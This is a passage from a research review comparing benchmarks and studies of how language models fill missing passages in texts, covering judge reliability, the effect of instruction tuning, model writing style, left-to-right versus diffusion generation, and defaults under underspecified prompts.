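| Doubao-pro | 5.58 | 5.24 | 5.14 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 5.19 | 5.51 | 5.28 |
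| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.12 | 5.08 | 4.85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.36 | 4.89 | 4.47 |
| Average | 5.55 | 5.51 | 5.29 |

Average scores in these results were nearly the same across tasks, and six of the ten models did better on guided writing than on completion. Feng and colleagues see a clear difficulty gradient, but they point to GPT-4o, which is an exception. Its score fell by 15% on guided writing and by nearly 19% on open writing. Without GPT-4o, the average for completion drops to 5.44, slightly below guided writing at 5.50. The results are poor evidence that gap-filling is easier than other writing, but they don't show a three-point drop either.

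HoWToBench is better suited to comparisons between tasks because its judge used largely the same prompts for each one, though the completion task had no format score. HoWToBench scored qualities such as language, logic and emotion separately and then combined the scores. Most of the prompts set the reference text's score at 6, but the logic prompt sets it at 8. Taken at face value, the averages mean that models from early 2025 wrote slightly worse than the references, by about the same margin on every task.

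Completion scores are still not fully comparable with scores on the other two tasks. Completion covers only creative genres, a category that includes argumentative essays. Contracts, plans and regulations, which were among the lowest-scoring genres, appear only in the other two tasks. One of the prompts has the judge assess whether the opening grabs the reader's attention, which makes little sense for a paragraph from the middle of an article. The prompts give the judge an instruction, a reference and a response, but have no separate place for the surrounding text. Unless that text was part of the instruction, the judge could not have noticed when a response contradicted a later paragraph, and completion scores would be too high.

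A simpler explanation for GPT-4o's 6.60 is that the model may have been scoring its own responses. The paper names GPT-4o as the evaluation model for methods that use an LLM judge, though it also mentions that several models assigned scores. If GPT-4o did favour its own responses, it must have done so mainly on completion, since it came only fourth on each of the other tasks. Length may also explain the score, because longer responses tended to score higher on completion, with a correlation of 0.38, but slightly lower on guided and open writing.

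HoWToBench also offers some evidence on whether more material helps. On completion tasks, the amount of input was unrelated to the score. On guided writing, longer inputs went with lower scores (a correlation of −0.44), and the team concluded that more information doesn't guarantee good writing. But the guidance was longer for practical documents than for creative ones, so the correlation could partly reflect the difficulty of writing practical documents such as contracts.

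### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in nearly everything that could affect a score.

| | C3EBench | HoWToBench |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of gaps | A prompt for the best passage, with human annotators | Annotators removed paragraphs by hand |
| Languages | Chinese and English | Chinese |
| Rubric | A different one for each task | Largely the same for all tasks |
| Judge | GPT-5.2, also one of the tested models | GPT-4o, possibly with others |
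| Models | 14, mostly from 2025 | Ten, from 2024 and early 2025 |

However, the two benchmarks probably share some gaps. Both papers print the article about innovation with the same passage missing. The average length of the Chinese gaps is also nearly the same in both benchmarks (422 and 431 characters), and so is the average length of the text around them (2,037 and 2,016). The 200 Chinese gaps in C3EBench may well come from the 379 in HoWToBench.

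If so, a newer model scored much lower on similar material. GPT-4o averaged 6.60 on completion in HoWToBench, while GPT-5.2 averaged 4.53 on gap-filling in C3EBench. The English gaps probably don't explain the difference. If GPT-5.2 had only matched the ten older models' average of 5.55 on the Chinese gaps, it would have had to score about 3.2 on the 150 English ones to average 4.53 overall. A score that low, close to the band for significant errors, is hard to believe for a model that writes fluent English. It is more likely that the change of judge and rubric lowered the Chinese scores too.

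So the 4.5 in C3EBench is weak evidence of how good the writing was in absolute terms. Newer models may nonetheless have a real weakness in gap-filling. Developers have worked hard on instruction-following since early 2025, and models may have improved faster at writing from briefs than at writing from context. HoWToBench is too old to show whether they have.

### A cleaner test

A better experiment would change only the instruction and keep the gaps, the surrounding text and the rubric the same. The researchers would choose the gaps by a rule that ignores quality, such as removing a random paragraph from the middle of each text. The first instruction would only ask the writer to fill the gap. The second would add the length, purpose and tone, and the third would also list the points made in the removed text.

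Professional writers who had never read the originals would fill the same gaps under the same instructions. Each of them could attempt a given gap only once, because they would remember the fuller instructions, but a model can start afresh every time. The question is then whether models gain more from the instructions than people do:

(model's score with full instructions − model's score with the bare instruction) − (human's score with full instructions − human's score with the bare instruction)

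Suppose the models rise from 4.5 on the bare task to 6, and the professionals from 5 to 6.5. Both gain 1.5 points, so the difference in gains is zero, and the models' low score on the bare task would reflect missing information that holds everyone back. If the professionals instead start at 6 and rise to 6.5, the models gain one point more than they do. That would suggest people get something from the context of the bare task that the models miss.

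The judges would read each response in its place in the text, without knowing who wrote it or which instruction the writer had. They would score the original in the same way instead of assuming that it is worth 6. They would need criteria that a writer with the bare instruction could meet, such as consistency with the later paragraphs and the quality of the prose. A separate score could record how much of the original's content each response contained. If the judges combined the two scores, responses to the fullest instruction would score highest because that instruction supplies the content.

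A second group of judges could score the same responses with the original beside them. If their scores were much lower than the first group's, and fell most where the original was brilliant or impossible to guess, then comparison with the original would explain a good part of the drop in C3EBench.

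## Do models fill gaps better when told more about the task?

Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026), in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, gave 20 models the same 9,142 gaps with five different prompts. The best prompt raised the average quality of the responses only from 3.70 to 3.80 out of 5. But the prompts described only the task, not what the missing passage should contain.

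### Five prompts for the same gap

Hossain and colleagues removed one to three consecutive sentences from each of 3,823 English texts. Some were five-sentence stories, either about everyday life, from the ROCStories collection, or written by people to go with a series of photographs. The rest were news articles, which averaged 33 sentences, and Wikipedia articles, which averaged 40. The models they tested date from 2024 or early 2025, and anyone can download them. They ranged from about 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

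Every prompt came with a short message telling the model to fill in the missing text. This table shows what each level added and the average scores.

| Level | What the prompt added | Judged quality (1 to 5) | Similarity to the original (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 3.70 | 0.298 |
| 1 | A request to guess the missing text, apparently with its length, and to put the answer between tags | 3.76 | 0.345 |
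| 2 | The number of sentences, the position of the gap, and the tags | 3.80 | 0.348 |
| 3 | The same three points as a bulleted list | 3.78 | 0.344 |
| 4 | A similar list with two worked examples | 3.64 | 0.295 |

GPT-4.1-mini judged each response in place in the text, without seeing the original passage. It scored the response on fluency, faithfulness to the surrounding text, connection to both sides of the gap, consistency with the story and how much it added. The similarity score is an average of five standard measures of how closely a response matches the original in wording or meaning.

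For Ruth's letter, the level 2 prompt would state that the second paragraph is missing and has three sentences. The bare prompt already showed where the gap was, so only the sentence count would further limit what the model could write.

Most of the rise in similarity came between levels 0 and 1, and better writing may not be the main reason. A response of the right length is more likely to resemble the original. The tags also made the answer easier to find. Models often added a preface or repeated the whole story, so Hossain and colleagues wrote rules to strip out the extra text. The rules recovered exactly the right words in 91.5% of the 400 responses used to develop them, and probably did a little worse on the rest.

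Knowing the length matters even more for diffusion models, which start with a set number of empty slots and fill them in any order. *DreamOn* (2026) reported that a standard diffusion model did much worse at replacing a missing sentence in ROCStories when it had too few or too many slots. An ordinary language model can stop at any point, so knowing the length helps it less.

### Which gaps and models benefited

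Among the ten largest models, the whole improvement came from gaps at the start of a text. From level 0 to the fuller description at level 2, the average for opening gaps rose from 3.63 to 3.80. It stayed at 3.82 for gaps in the middle, like Ruth's, and fell from 3.86 to 3.78 for gaps at the end. Opening gaps made up 58% of the test, so they had the most influence on the overall average. When a text starts with a blank and the prompt says little, a model may continue from the end of the text instead of filling the blank, and naming the gap's position would correct this.

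Sixteen of the 20 models scored higher at level 2 than at level 0. The other four scored lower: LLaMA-3.3-70B fell from 3.71 to 3.65, Qwen-2.5-7B from 3.82 to 3.76, Qwen-2.5-14B from 3.82 to 3.74 and LLaMA-3.2-1B from 3.79 to 3.61. When Hossain and colleagues repeated part of the test five times with four of the models, the averages varied very little, so these drops are probably not due to chance, but most are so small that few readers would notice them.

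The drop at level 4 is weak evidence against worked examples in general. Both examples used the sentence about the quick brown fox and the lazy dog, with "fox" as the answer in one and "brown fox" in the other. The prompt then included an instruction to follow these examples, even though the task was to write up to three sentences. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the examples drew the models' attention away from the story. A simpler explanation is that they encouraged very short answers. The smallest DeepSeek model's score fell from 3.32 to 2.33, while Mistral Small and the largest Gemma model did slightly better with the examples. Examples of well-filled gaps in similar stories might have helped.

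Asking the models to reason made little difference either. Hossain and colleagues added four kinds of reasoning instruction to the level 2 prompt and tested them on the ten largest models, which had averaged 3.80 without them. The models averaged 3.82 when told to reason step by step, and 3.81 both when told to work out the most likely event and when told to work out causes and effects. Their average fell to 3.65 when they were told to consider alternative events, perhaps because this encouraged them to depart from the story. But the team limited responses to twice the length of the missing text. If that limit applied here too, the models had almost no room to reason, so the result is weak evidence about current models that think at length before they write.

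The amount of surrounding text seemed to matter more than the prompt. When the first three sentences of a five-sentence story were missing, 16% of responses averaged below 2, compared with fewer than 2% in texts of 20 sentences or more. But length doesn't fully explain the results. For gaps in the middle, 67% of responses to the ROCStories texts averaged above 4, about the same as for news articles (65%). Only 49% did for the photograph stories, which are just as short but were written by people who could see pictures that the models could not.

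### What the judge rewarded

Larger models did not score higher. Gemma-2-2B, one of the smallest models tested, had the best average at any level, 4.02. Within several model families, the larger models also did not outscore the smaller ones, as these level 2 scores show.

| Model | Judged quality | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.99 | 0.337 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 3.79 | 0.360 |
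| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 3.93 | 0.357 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 3.65 | 0.375 |
| Mistral Nemo (12B) | 3.85 | 0.357 |
| Mistral Small (24B) | 3.72 | 0.371 |

In each pair, the larger model's text was closer to what the human author wrote, but the judge scored it lower. Hossain and colleagues conclude that gap-filling depends more on sensitivity to context than on model size. The rubric may also be responsible, because it required the judge to deduct marks for facts that the surrounding text does not imply, and human authors often include such facts. In one story, Quinn goes to the library and returns some books five weeks later. In the missing passage, she also picks up some copies of *Vogue*, which nothing in the story implies. A model wrote instead that she borrowed several mysteries and read them one after another until five weeks had passed. The judge gave this version a 4 for its connection to the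 text on both sides and a 5 for everything else.

The judge did not score the originals, so we don't know whether the human authors would have beaten the models, and they might well have lost. In C3EBench, by contrast, the judge compared each response with a passage, often one picked for its quality.

Across the models, the judged scores were almost unrelated to the similarity scores. The strongest correlation between any of the five qualities and any of the five similarity measures was 0.14, where 1 would mean they ranked the models identically. We would expect this if a gap has many good answers, as Donahue and colleagues' leftover pasta example showed.

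The judge also missed some plain mistakes. A Wikipedia article about Chester, a small town in Arkansas, was missing its figures for people living alone. One model wrote that they made up 28.6% of households. This was impossible, because the text just before the gap put all non-family households at 25.7%, and the US census counts people who live alone in that group. The judge gave the response full marks on all five qualities. Another response broke off mid-sentence, probably because it had reached the length limit, and still got a 5 for fluency. Hossain and colleagues include both among their examples of high-quality responses.

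To check the judge, two researchers scored 300 responses with the same rubric. Their scores correlated moderately with the judge's (0.60 and 0.56). A second judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, also scored four models on a tenth of the gaps. The two judges agreed closely on the difference between Gemma-2-2B and a much larger DeepSeek model, but they ranked OLMo-2-13B and Mistral Nemo in opposite orders. Changing the judge raised OLMo's average by 0.24, more than twice what the fuller instructions added. The comparison between prompts is more reliable than the ranking of models, because the same judge scored all five levels. It could still be misleading if the judge favors something that the fuller prompts happen to encourage.

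### Whole paragraphs and newer models

The gaps in this test are much shorter than those in C3EBench, where the missing English passages average about 400 tokens. *MGAL* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on gaps closer to that length. It removed whole paragraphs from United Nations reports averaging about 34,000 tokens, in six languages. GPT-4 chose paragraphs that had a clear role, such as introducing a topic or drawing a conclusion, and content that a reader could infer from nearby text. Human annotators then checked the choices. The prompt asked for coherent paragraphs of at least two or three sentences in the style of the report, but did not say what they should contain.

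The study tested twelve models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three language models were shown the original paragraph and the ones on either side, and gave each response scores out of 20 for five qualities. People then scored the English and Chinese responses on the same scale. The averages were as follows.

| Quality | LLM judges | People |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original's topic and main claims | 4.68 | 5.00 |
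| Follows on from the neighbouring paragraphs | 10.90 | 11.70 |
| Gets names, dates, numbers and events right | 4.93 | 5.39 |
| Follows instructions | 5.70 | 5.72 |
| Uses the right format | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Total out of 100 | 46.08 | 48.02 |

More than 40% of the total score came from the format alone. The scores for topic and for names and numbers were very low, but they depend heavily on matching the original, so a paragraph that made a different but sensible recommendation would lose marks on both. The score for following on from the neighbouring paragraphs better shows how well the models used the context, and it was only a little over half marks.

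The low score for following instructions is odd, since the prompt asked for little and the models followed the format almost perfectly. The judges saw the response, the original and the neighbouring paragraphs, but apparently not the models' prompt. The judges may have treated differences from the original as failures to follow instructions.

A careful writer who didn't know the original could have avoided some of the errors by reading more closely or leaving out details. Li, Xu and colleagues describe responses that confidently reported a policy as already in force when the surrounding text only recommended it. Others named organisations and dates that appeared nowhere in the report.

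The ranking of the models is less reliable. People gave DeepSeek V3.1 the highest total, but the LLM judges put it eighth. The judges scored GPT-5 below average, while people ranked it third. Part of this disagreement could be because the judges scored all six languages and people scored only two. Two of the smaller models also have identical scores from the judges in every column, which is probably a copying error.

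Li, Xu and colleagues did not change the instructions for this task, but they did for a related one, in which they removed nine or twelve single sentences from a report. They gave the model a list of all the removed sentences, plus one or two false ones, and the model had to match sentences to gaps. The team then moved the instructions to different places in the report without changing the gaps or the choices. Accuracy improved for gaps near the instructions and fell for those further away. So in a very long document, the position of the instructions can matter as well as their content.

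This matching task also shows how well models do when they have the missing content and only need to put it in the right place. In the English reports, GPT-5 chose the right sentence for 53% of the gaps. It put a sentence from elsewhere in the report into 22%, left 17% without an answer and chose a false sentence for 8%. Claude Sonnet 4 got only 25% right. UN reports are an unusually hard case because they are full of similar sentences with the same names and dates. But the models had trouble working out what belonged in each gap even though they didn't have to guess facts or write prose, so missing information can't explain their errors.

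### Telling the model what the passage contains

A summary of what the missing passage should contain would rule out far more responses than anything in the five prompts. Several recent tests include something like this, but for other purposes.

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, had small Qwen models write the next chapter of recent novels. The models received a sketch of the whole story, a summary of the story so far, notes on the main characters, the previous chapter and a synopsis of the chapter to come. The synopsis averaged 7.4% of the chapter's length, so the models had to supply most of the detail themselves. For one chapter of Liz Moore's *The God of the Woods*, the synopsis includes the sentence "Peter tells Carl that his son is missing." The sentence leaves out two details from the novel, that Carl gets the news by telephone and that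 he is surprised to hear Peter himself instead of one of his staff.

They then tested whether it helped for a model to expand the synopsis into a detailed plan before writing. They measured how much the plan improved the model's ability to predict the real chapter, using perplexity:

improvement = (1 − perplexity with the plan ÷ perplexity without the plan) × 100

Before any training, plans from the larger Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, gave an average improvement of −0.06%, so they did not help. The researchers then trained the model by rewarding it for plans that increased the improvement, with the full reward given at 2%. In side-by-side comparisons, people preferred the chapters written from the trained model's plans on almost every criterion. The plans contained no new facts about the real chapter, since the model had produced them from material it already had. Good, more detailed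 directions can therefore improve the writing without adding information.

The same formula could measure the value of a content brief if the synopsis replaced the plan. A low perplexity would show how much of the real chapter the synopsis had made predictable, but it would not prove that the model could write a good chapter.

*SUMONE* (2026) uses a design even closer to a test of a content brief. A model sees the history of an AI agent's work with some segments removed, along with another model's summary of those segments, and has to reconstruct the missing text. This is meant to measure the quality of the summary, since a better one should allow a more accurate reconstruction. The same method could compare a full summary with a vague one or none, using stories or articles in place of the agent's history and readers to judge the results.

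Fiction tests offer some indirect evidence from stronger models. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and counted the contradictions, such as a character whose name changes. Some prompts gave only a minimal plot. Others gave an opening to continue, an outline to expand, or a beginning and an ending with the middle missing. GPT-5 made the fewest errors overall, at 0.11 per 10,000 words, compared with 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most models made more errors per 10,000 words with only a minimal plot than with the other prompts, including those with a missing middle. But each kind of prompt used different stories, and counting contradictions doesn't measure whether a story is interesting.

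A content brief also helps only if the model follows it. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026), a model wrote books chapter by chapter from its own plans. The chapters matched their plans less and less as the books went on, and the later chapters left out a substantial part of the planned content.

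## Why might a model that follows instructions well write poorly from context?

In C3EBench, GLM-4.7 was nearly as good as Grok 4 at writing from full briefs but much worse at filling in missing passages. The cause may be the training that turns a base model into a chatbot, or the left-to-right order in which most models write. The model may instead lack information about how long the missing passage should be.

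### The instruction-tuning tax

A base model is trained only to work out what belongs in a text. Later training on instructions can erase some of that skill.

Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, tested this on computer code. They compared the base and tuned versions of seven models from the Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder families, ranging from 1.3 billion to 33 billion parameters. In the gap-filling tasks, a model had to supply a missing line or block, given the code before and after it. In the completion tasks, it had to write the next part of a program, given the code so far and an English description of what that part should do. This table shows the percentage of tasks the Qwen models solved before and after tuning.

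| Parameters | Gaps: HumanEval | Gaps: SAFIM | Gaps: ClassEval | Completion: ClassEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 43 → 62 | 40 → 40 | 75 → 67 | 38 → 49 |
| 7 billion | 71 → 62 | 48 → 46 | 80 → 75 | 36 → 58 |
| 14 billion | 73 → 55 | 63 → 55 | 82 → 79 | 36 → 64 |
| 32 billion | 73 → 70 | 70 → 57 | 84 → 80 | 55 → 60 |

Chang and colleagues call the losses an "instruction-tuning tax". They name two exceptions, the smallest Qwen model and the largest DeepSeek model, and suggest that the Qwen model may have memorised some of the problems. Both are only partial exceptions, because the Qwen model improved greatly on HumanEval but got worse on ClassEval, and the DeepSeek model gained about three points on HumanEval but fell from 64% to 11% on SAFIM.

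A fall that steep probably comes more from the form of the answers than from a lost understanding of code. When Chang and colleagues read samples of 50 failed answers, they found that tuned models often wrote more than the gap needed. For the middle-sized DeepSeek model, which fell from 60% to 24% on SAFIM, unnecessary code accounted for 10% of the failures before tuning and 58% after. Scores also depend on the method of testing. *DreamOn* reports 92.6% on the HumanEval gaps for what appears to be the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model that scored 71% here. That difference is larger than any loss from tuning in the table.

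To see when the losses appear, Chang and colleagues tuned this Qwen model themselves, first on 75,000 examples of instructions and answers and then on 110,000 more, and tested it at 12 points during the process. The model learned to write code from instructions almost at once. After 5% of the first set, it solved 81.7% of a group of basic programming problems, the same share as at the end. It took longer to improve on data-science problems, where its score rose from about 15% to 38% during the second stage.

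The average gap-filling score fell from 66% to 64% over the same training, but this could be noise, since the SAFIM score alone varied between 37% and 51% from one test to another. Completion scores rose from 36% to 59% on ClassEval but fell from 40% to 28% on another benchmark. Qwen's own tuned version of the model loses about five points on the same gaps, so a developer's full tuning may do more harm than this small imitation of it.

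The results look a little like those from C3EBench. Tuned models did better when a description told them what to write, and worse when they had to work out a missing line mostly from the code around it. However, the tasks differ in more than the description. ClassEval completion requires a whole function, while ClassEval gap-filling requires a single line that matches the original exactly. Chang and colleagues also marked the gaps with special symbols from the models' original training instead of asking in words. A tuned model could therefore lose points for forgetting that format, even though people wouldn't use it to ask for help with a letter.

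The habit of writing too much is more likely to carry over to prose. In Hossain and colleagues' study, models also added prefaces or repeated the whole story when the task was to write a few missing sentences.

Tuning doesn't always hurt, either. In *Diffusion LMs Can Approximate Optimal Infilling Lengths Implicitly*, Liu, Yang and Su (2026) tested the base and tuned versions of LLaDA, a diffusion model, on filling one-line gaps in code. The tuned version solved 49.7% on average and the base version 44.8%.

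### An assistant's style

Tuning could also change how a model writes without harming its understanding of a text. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models roughly the first 500 words of human texts, including news, fiction, academic articles and television scripts. They asked the models to write 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, then compared each continuation with the human author's next 500 words on 66 features of vocabulary and grammar.

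GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate. One of its sentences has two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It also used nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") at 2.1 times the human rate. The word "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts.

The evidence about tuning comes from Llama 3, because Meta released both base and tuned versions. The base versions used most of the features at close to human rates, while the tuned versions showed much the same patterns as GPT-4o. A fairly simple program could still tell the base versions' texts from human ones about 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The larger Llama models were no closer to human writing than the smaller ones.

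Writing can have human-like grammar and still be bad. The base models tended to repeat themselves, and one text by the smaller Llama model contains the name Deborah 308 times.

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, ran a similar test on 16 models, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. They combined the features into six dimensions, such as how narrative a text is. Human authors also change style a little as they go along, so the score for each dimension allows for this:

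*b* = average difference between the human and model continuations ÷ standard error of the difference between the two parts of the human text

A model's overall score is the square root of the sum of its six squared *b* values, and a lower score means a closer match. The base version of Llama 3.1 did best in English. Its continuations differed from the human ones by about as much as the first and second parts of the human texts differed from each other.

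The oldest base model, OpenAI's davinci-002, also did well, especially on a dimension where most of the others failed. Those models tended to spell out references that the human authors had left the situation to make clear, writing something like "in the bathroom on Sunday" instead of "in here yesterday". In a passage from a memoir, Llama kept to the author's plain way of talking about hope, while GPT-4.5 wrote of "real, deep, soul-sustaining hope".

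The comparison between base and tuned models was not quite even. Base models simply continued the text, but tuned models tended to summarise it, rate it or answer questions in it, so Milička and colleagues had to instruct them to continue it and asked for at least 5,000 words.

Another test suggests that some of the style comes from the role a model is playing. Milička and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo with either a short instruction to continue the text or the long system prompt that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT. With the long prompt, its English style was closer to GPT-4's and GPT-4o's than to its own style with the short prompt. Tuning may make the assistant role the default, but the prompt can evidently strengthen or weaken it.

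Language matters as well. The best model in Czech matched its human authors about as badly as the worst models did in English.

Work from 2026 still finds recognisable styles. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models imitated individual reviewers, but each model's reviews still formed a separate cluster. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found half as many pronouns in essays written with models as in people's own essays. Even when the models were supposed to make minimal edits, they cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. According to *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), people use a larger vocabulary and vary their phrases more than models do. In *StoryScope*, Russell and colleagues found shared plot habits in models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But none of these studies compared a model with its own base version,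 so they can't show whether tuning caused the style.

A style like this is probably a bigger problem when the model fills a gap than when it writes a whole piece, because the author's sentences surround the model's. In Ruth's letter, it might produce "I would greatly appreciate your assistance in arranging an inspection, ensuring that the issue receives prompt attention." Ruth, who has put a bucket under the leak and tells her landlord to ring her, wouldn't write that. The sentence would look much less odd in a letter written entirely by the model. This could explain part of the low gap-filling scores, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

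### Writing from left to right

Predicting each word from the ones before it is awkward when the most useful clue comes later, as "neither day" does in Ruth's letter. Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, dealt with this by rearranging the documents that a model learns from. With Ruth's complete letter, the procedure would go like this:

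1. Cut the letter in two places to give a beginning (the greeting and the leak), a middle (the request for a plumber) and an end ("If neither day suits" and the rest).
2. Move the middle to the end, so that the order is beginning, end, middle.
3. Put a special marker before each part to identify it.
4. Train the model in the usual way to predict each next word. By the time it gets to the request for a plumber, "neither day" is among the words it has already read.

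To fill a real gap, a program supplies the beginning and the end with their markers, then the marker for the middle, and the model writes what comes next. Donahue and colleagues had already used a similar arrangement. Bavarian and colleagues found that rearranging a large share of the training documents did not make the model worse at ordinary left-to-right writing. The method has since become standard for code models.

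A chatbot can also read the later text before it writes if the user pastes the whole letter into the prompt, but it may still use that text poorly. In *Discrete Diffusion Language Models for Interactive Radiology Report Drafting*, Van Puyvelde, Gulluk and colleagues (2026) compared two Google models of the same size and family. Gemma 4 writes from left to right, while DiffusionGemma revises all the words in a passage over several steps, using the text on both sides at each step.

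Van Puyvelde and colleagues removed one sentence from near the middle of each of 249 chest X-ray reports. Each model wrote two replacements for it, one given only the earlier text and one given the text on both sides. This table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged that the replacement meant the same as the original.

| Model | Earlier text only | Text on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma | 15.7% | 28.5% |
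| Gemma 4 | 27.3% | 25.7% |

The later text helped DiffusionGemma significantly but made no significant difference to Gemma 4. In one report, the missing sentence mentioned minimal vascular congestion, and the later text included "Possible mild vascular congestion". DiffusionGemma reported mild congestion. Gemma 4 had the same words in its prompt but wrote that the lungs were clear.

With text on both sides, though, the two models scored almost the same. DiffusionGemma gained so much partly because it did so badly with the earlier text alone. Some of its attempts broke off mid-phrase, such as "There are surgical clips in the right", perhaps because the gap had a fixed number of slots. The judge was also strict. It gave Gemma 4 no credit for "The pleural spaces are clear" when the original said there was no pleural effusion or pneumothorax, which means nearly the same thing.

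For code, the order of writing seems to matter little once a left-to-right model has been trained to fill gaps. *DreamOn* let diffusion models add and remove slots as they worked. With this change, the diffusion model DreamCoder-7B solved 92.1% of one-line gaps, compared with 92.6% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a left-to-right model trained on gap-filling. On gaps of several lines, the diffusion model did better, by 63.8% to 58.7%. Left-to-right writing also can't explain why GLM-4.7 did much worse than Grok 4 in C3EBench, because both models write that way.

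A model might also read the surrounding text but give it too little weight. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, gave false statements, such as that London is the capital of France, to models with up to 30 billion parameters, then asked yes-or-no questions to see whether the models accepted them. Most tuned versions accepted the statements about as often as their base versions, or less often. Qwen3-8B was an exception: its tuned version accepted them about 18 percentage points more often.

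This is only indirect evidence that tuning makes models rely less on context. Ignoring a false statement is often right, and a model that ignores the claim that London is the capital of France may still infer from context that Ruth needs to offer two days.

### Not knowing the length

Ruth's missing paragraph could have had one sentence or six, and diffusion models are particularly sensitive to a wrong length. Liu and colleagues tested the base version of LLaDA on one-line gaps in code with 4, 8, 16 and 32 slots. It solved an average of 44.5% of them across those lengths, but 87.6% when it had the same number of slots as the original line. In one example, the original line took up ten slots. The tuned version cut the line short when it had four slots and added code that could divide by zero when it had 16.

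LLaDA can give some indication of the right length before it writes anything. For each empty slot, it calculates how likely each possible token is. Liu and colleagues took the highest probability in each slot and averaged them to get the model's confidence at a length of *L* slots:

*Φ*(*L*) = sum of the highest probabilities in all the slots ÷ *L*

Confidence usually falls as the number of slots grows, but it has a small peak near the length of the original. To make the peak easier to find, Liu and colleagues divided the confidence at each length, *Φ*(*L*), by the confidence normally expected at that length. They then tried longer and shorter gaps until this ratio stopped improving. In their main test, this method raised the base model's average from 44.8% to 65.5% without further training.

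The gains in prose were smaller. Liu and colleagues removed two to eight tokens at a time from short stories, scientific abstracts and restaurant and shop reviews. For the stories, their method raised a score for word overlap with the original from 15.0 to 19.5 out of 100. They suggest that a gap in prose can be filled well by text of several different lengths, so the model's confidence doesn't peak sharply at one length. Word overlap is also a poor measure when a gap has several good answers, so the score may understate the improvement. Even the longest gaps were only about a phrase long, so these results are weak evidence of how well the method would fill in missing paragraphs.

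A left-to-right model can write too much or too little, even though it has no fixed number of slots to fill. If it filled one of the long gaps in C3EBench with a short link between the surrounding paragraphs, the result might be coherent but lose marks because it contained much less than the original.

So far there is little evidence that not knowing the length of a gap is a serious problem for left-to-right models. When Hossain and colleagues told their models how many sentences were missing, along with other details, the writing barely improved. But the gaps were at most three sentences long, so the models had much less room to misjudge the length than they would with longer gaps.

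### What remains untested on the leading models

None of these experiments used the leading models of late 2026. The evidence for an instruction-tuning tax comes from open code models that are about two years old or more. Outside researchers can't easily repeat the comparison on the best commercial models, because the companies don't usually release the base versions. Without those, researchers can test the style of the tuned models but can't separate the effect of tuning from that of the original training.

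The other two explanations would be easier to test, since neither requires a base model. Researchers could give a chatbot Ruth's letter with and without the last paragraph and count how often it offers exactly two days. They could also write half of the prompts to include the length of the missing passage. If scores on long gaps rose sharply when the prompt stated it, users could get much of the improvement by adding a few words to their prompts.

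Results for models that reason before they answer may well differ from those for older models. Such a model can draft a paragraph, compare it with the later text and revise it, which would avoid much of the difficulty of writing from left to right. Van Puyvelde and colleagues' comparison of Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma doesn't show how often a leading model would do this, or whether it would change more than the number of days.

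## What do models supply when a prompt leaves requirements out?

If a developer forgets to mention visas in a travel assistant's prompt, the model follows its default behavior. Yang and colleagues measured how often that behavior is what the developer would have asked for.

### Testing for a visa reminder

The study covers three tasks: giving travel advice, describing products for an online shop and explaining computer code. Each task has 20 requirements that a developer might want. About a third came from prompts already in use. GPT-4o suggested the others, either by brainstorming or by studying the mistakes of smaller models. Three annotators marked the requirements they thought important, and a suggestion was kept if at least one of them marked it.

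One travel requirement was that the response should mention any visa or entry rules for the places it recommends. The test worked like this:

1. The researchers put the 20 travel requirements in a random order, as if around a circle, and wrote 20 prompts. Each prompt had a one-line description of the task followed by ten neighbouring requirements from the circle. Ten of the prompts therefore included the visa requirement and ten did not.
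2. Each model answered the same 100 travel questions under every prompt.
3. A checker decided whether each response met the visa requirement. OpenAI's o3-mini had written a step-by-step plan for judging it, and GPT-4.1 mini followed the plan.
4. The researchers compared the share of responses that passed when the prompt mentioned visas with the share that passed when it didn't.

They repeated this for all 60 requirements, using a short program as the checker where that was enough. A human annotator reviewed 1,095 of the checkers' decisions and agreed with 95.6% of them.

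The checkers were told to pass a response if the requirement didn't apply. A response about a weekend close to home would pass the visa check whether or not it mentioned visas, so a model that added a visa reminder to every response would always pass. The score measures whether travellers got the reminder when they needed it, but not whether the model worked out that they needed it.

### How often the defaults were right

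Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini. Accuracy was 22.6 percentage points lower on average when the prompt left a requirement out, and 93.1 points lower in the worst case. But in 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This table shows how that share varied.

| Kind of requirement | Share of cases in which models met it at least 98% of the time, unprompted |
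|---|---|
| Format | 70.7% |
| Content | 39.9% |
| Style | 32.0% |
| Applies to every response | 53.2% |
| Applies only in some situations | 22.9% |
| Taken from existing prompts | 65.2% |
| Suggested by brainstorming | 40.0% |
| Suggested by smaller models' mistakes | 21.5% |

Models often opened with a summary or avoided special characters without being asked. Yang and colleagues think developers train models to have these general habits. However, only about five of the 60 requirements concerned format, so a different list could easily change the 70.7% figure.

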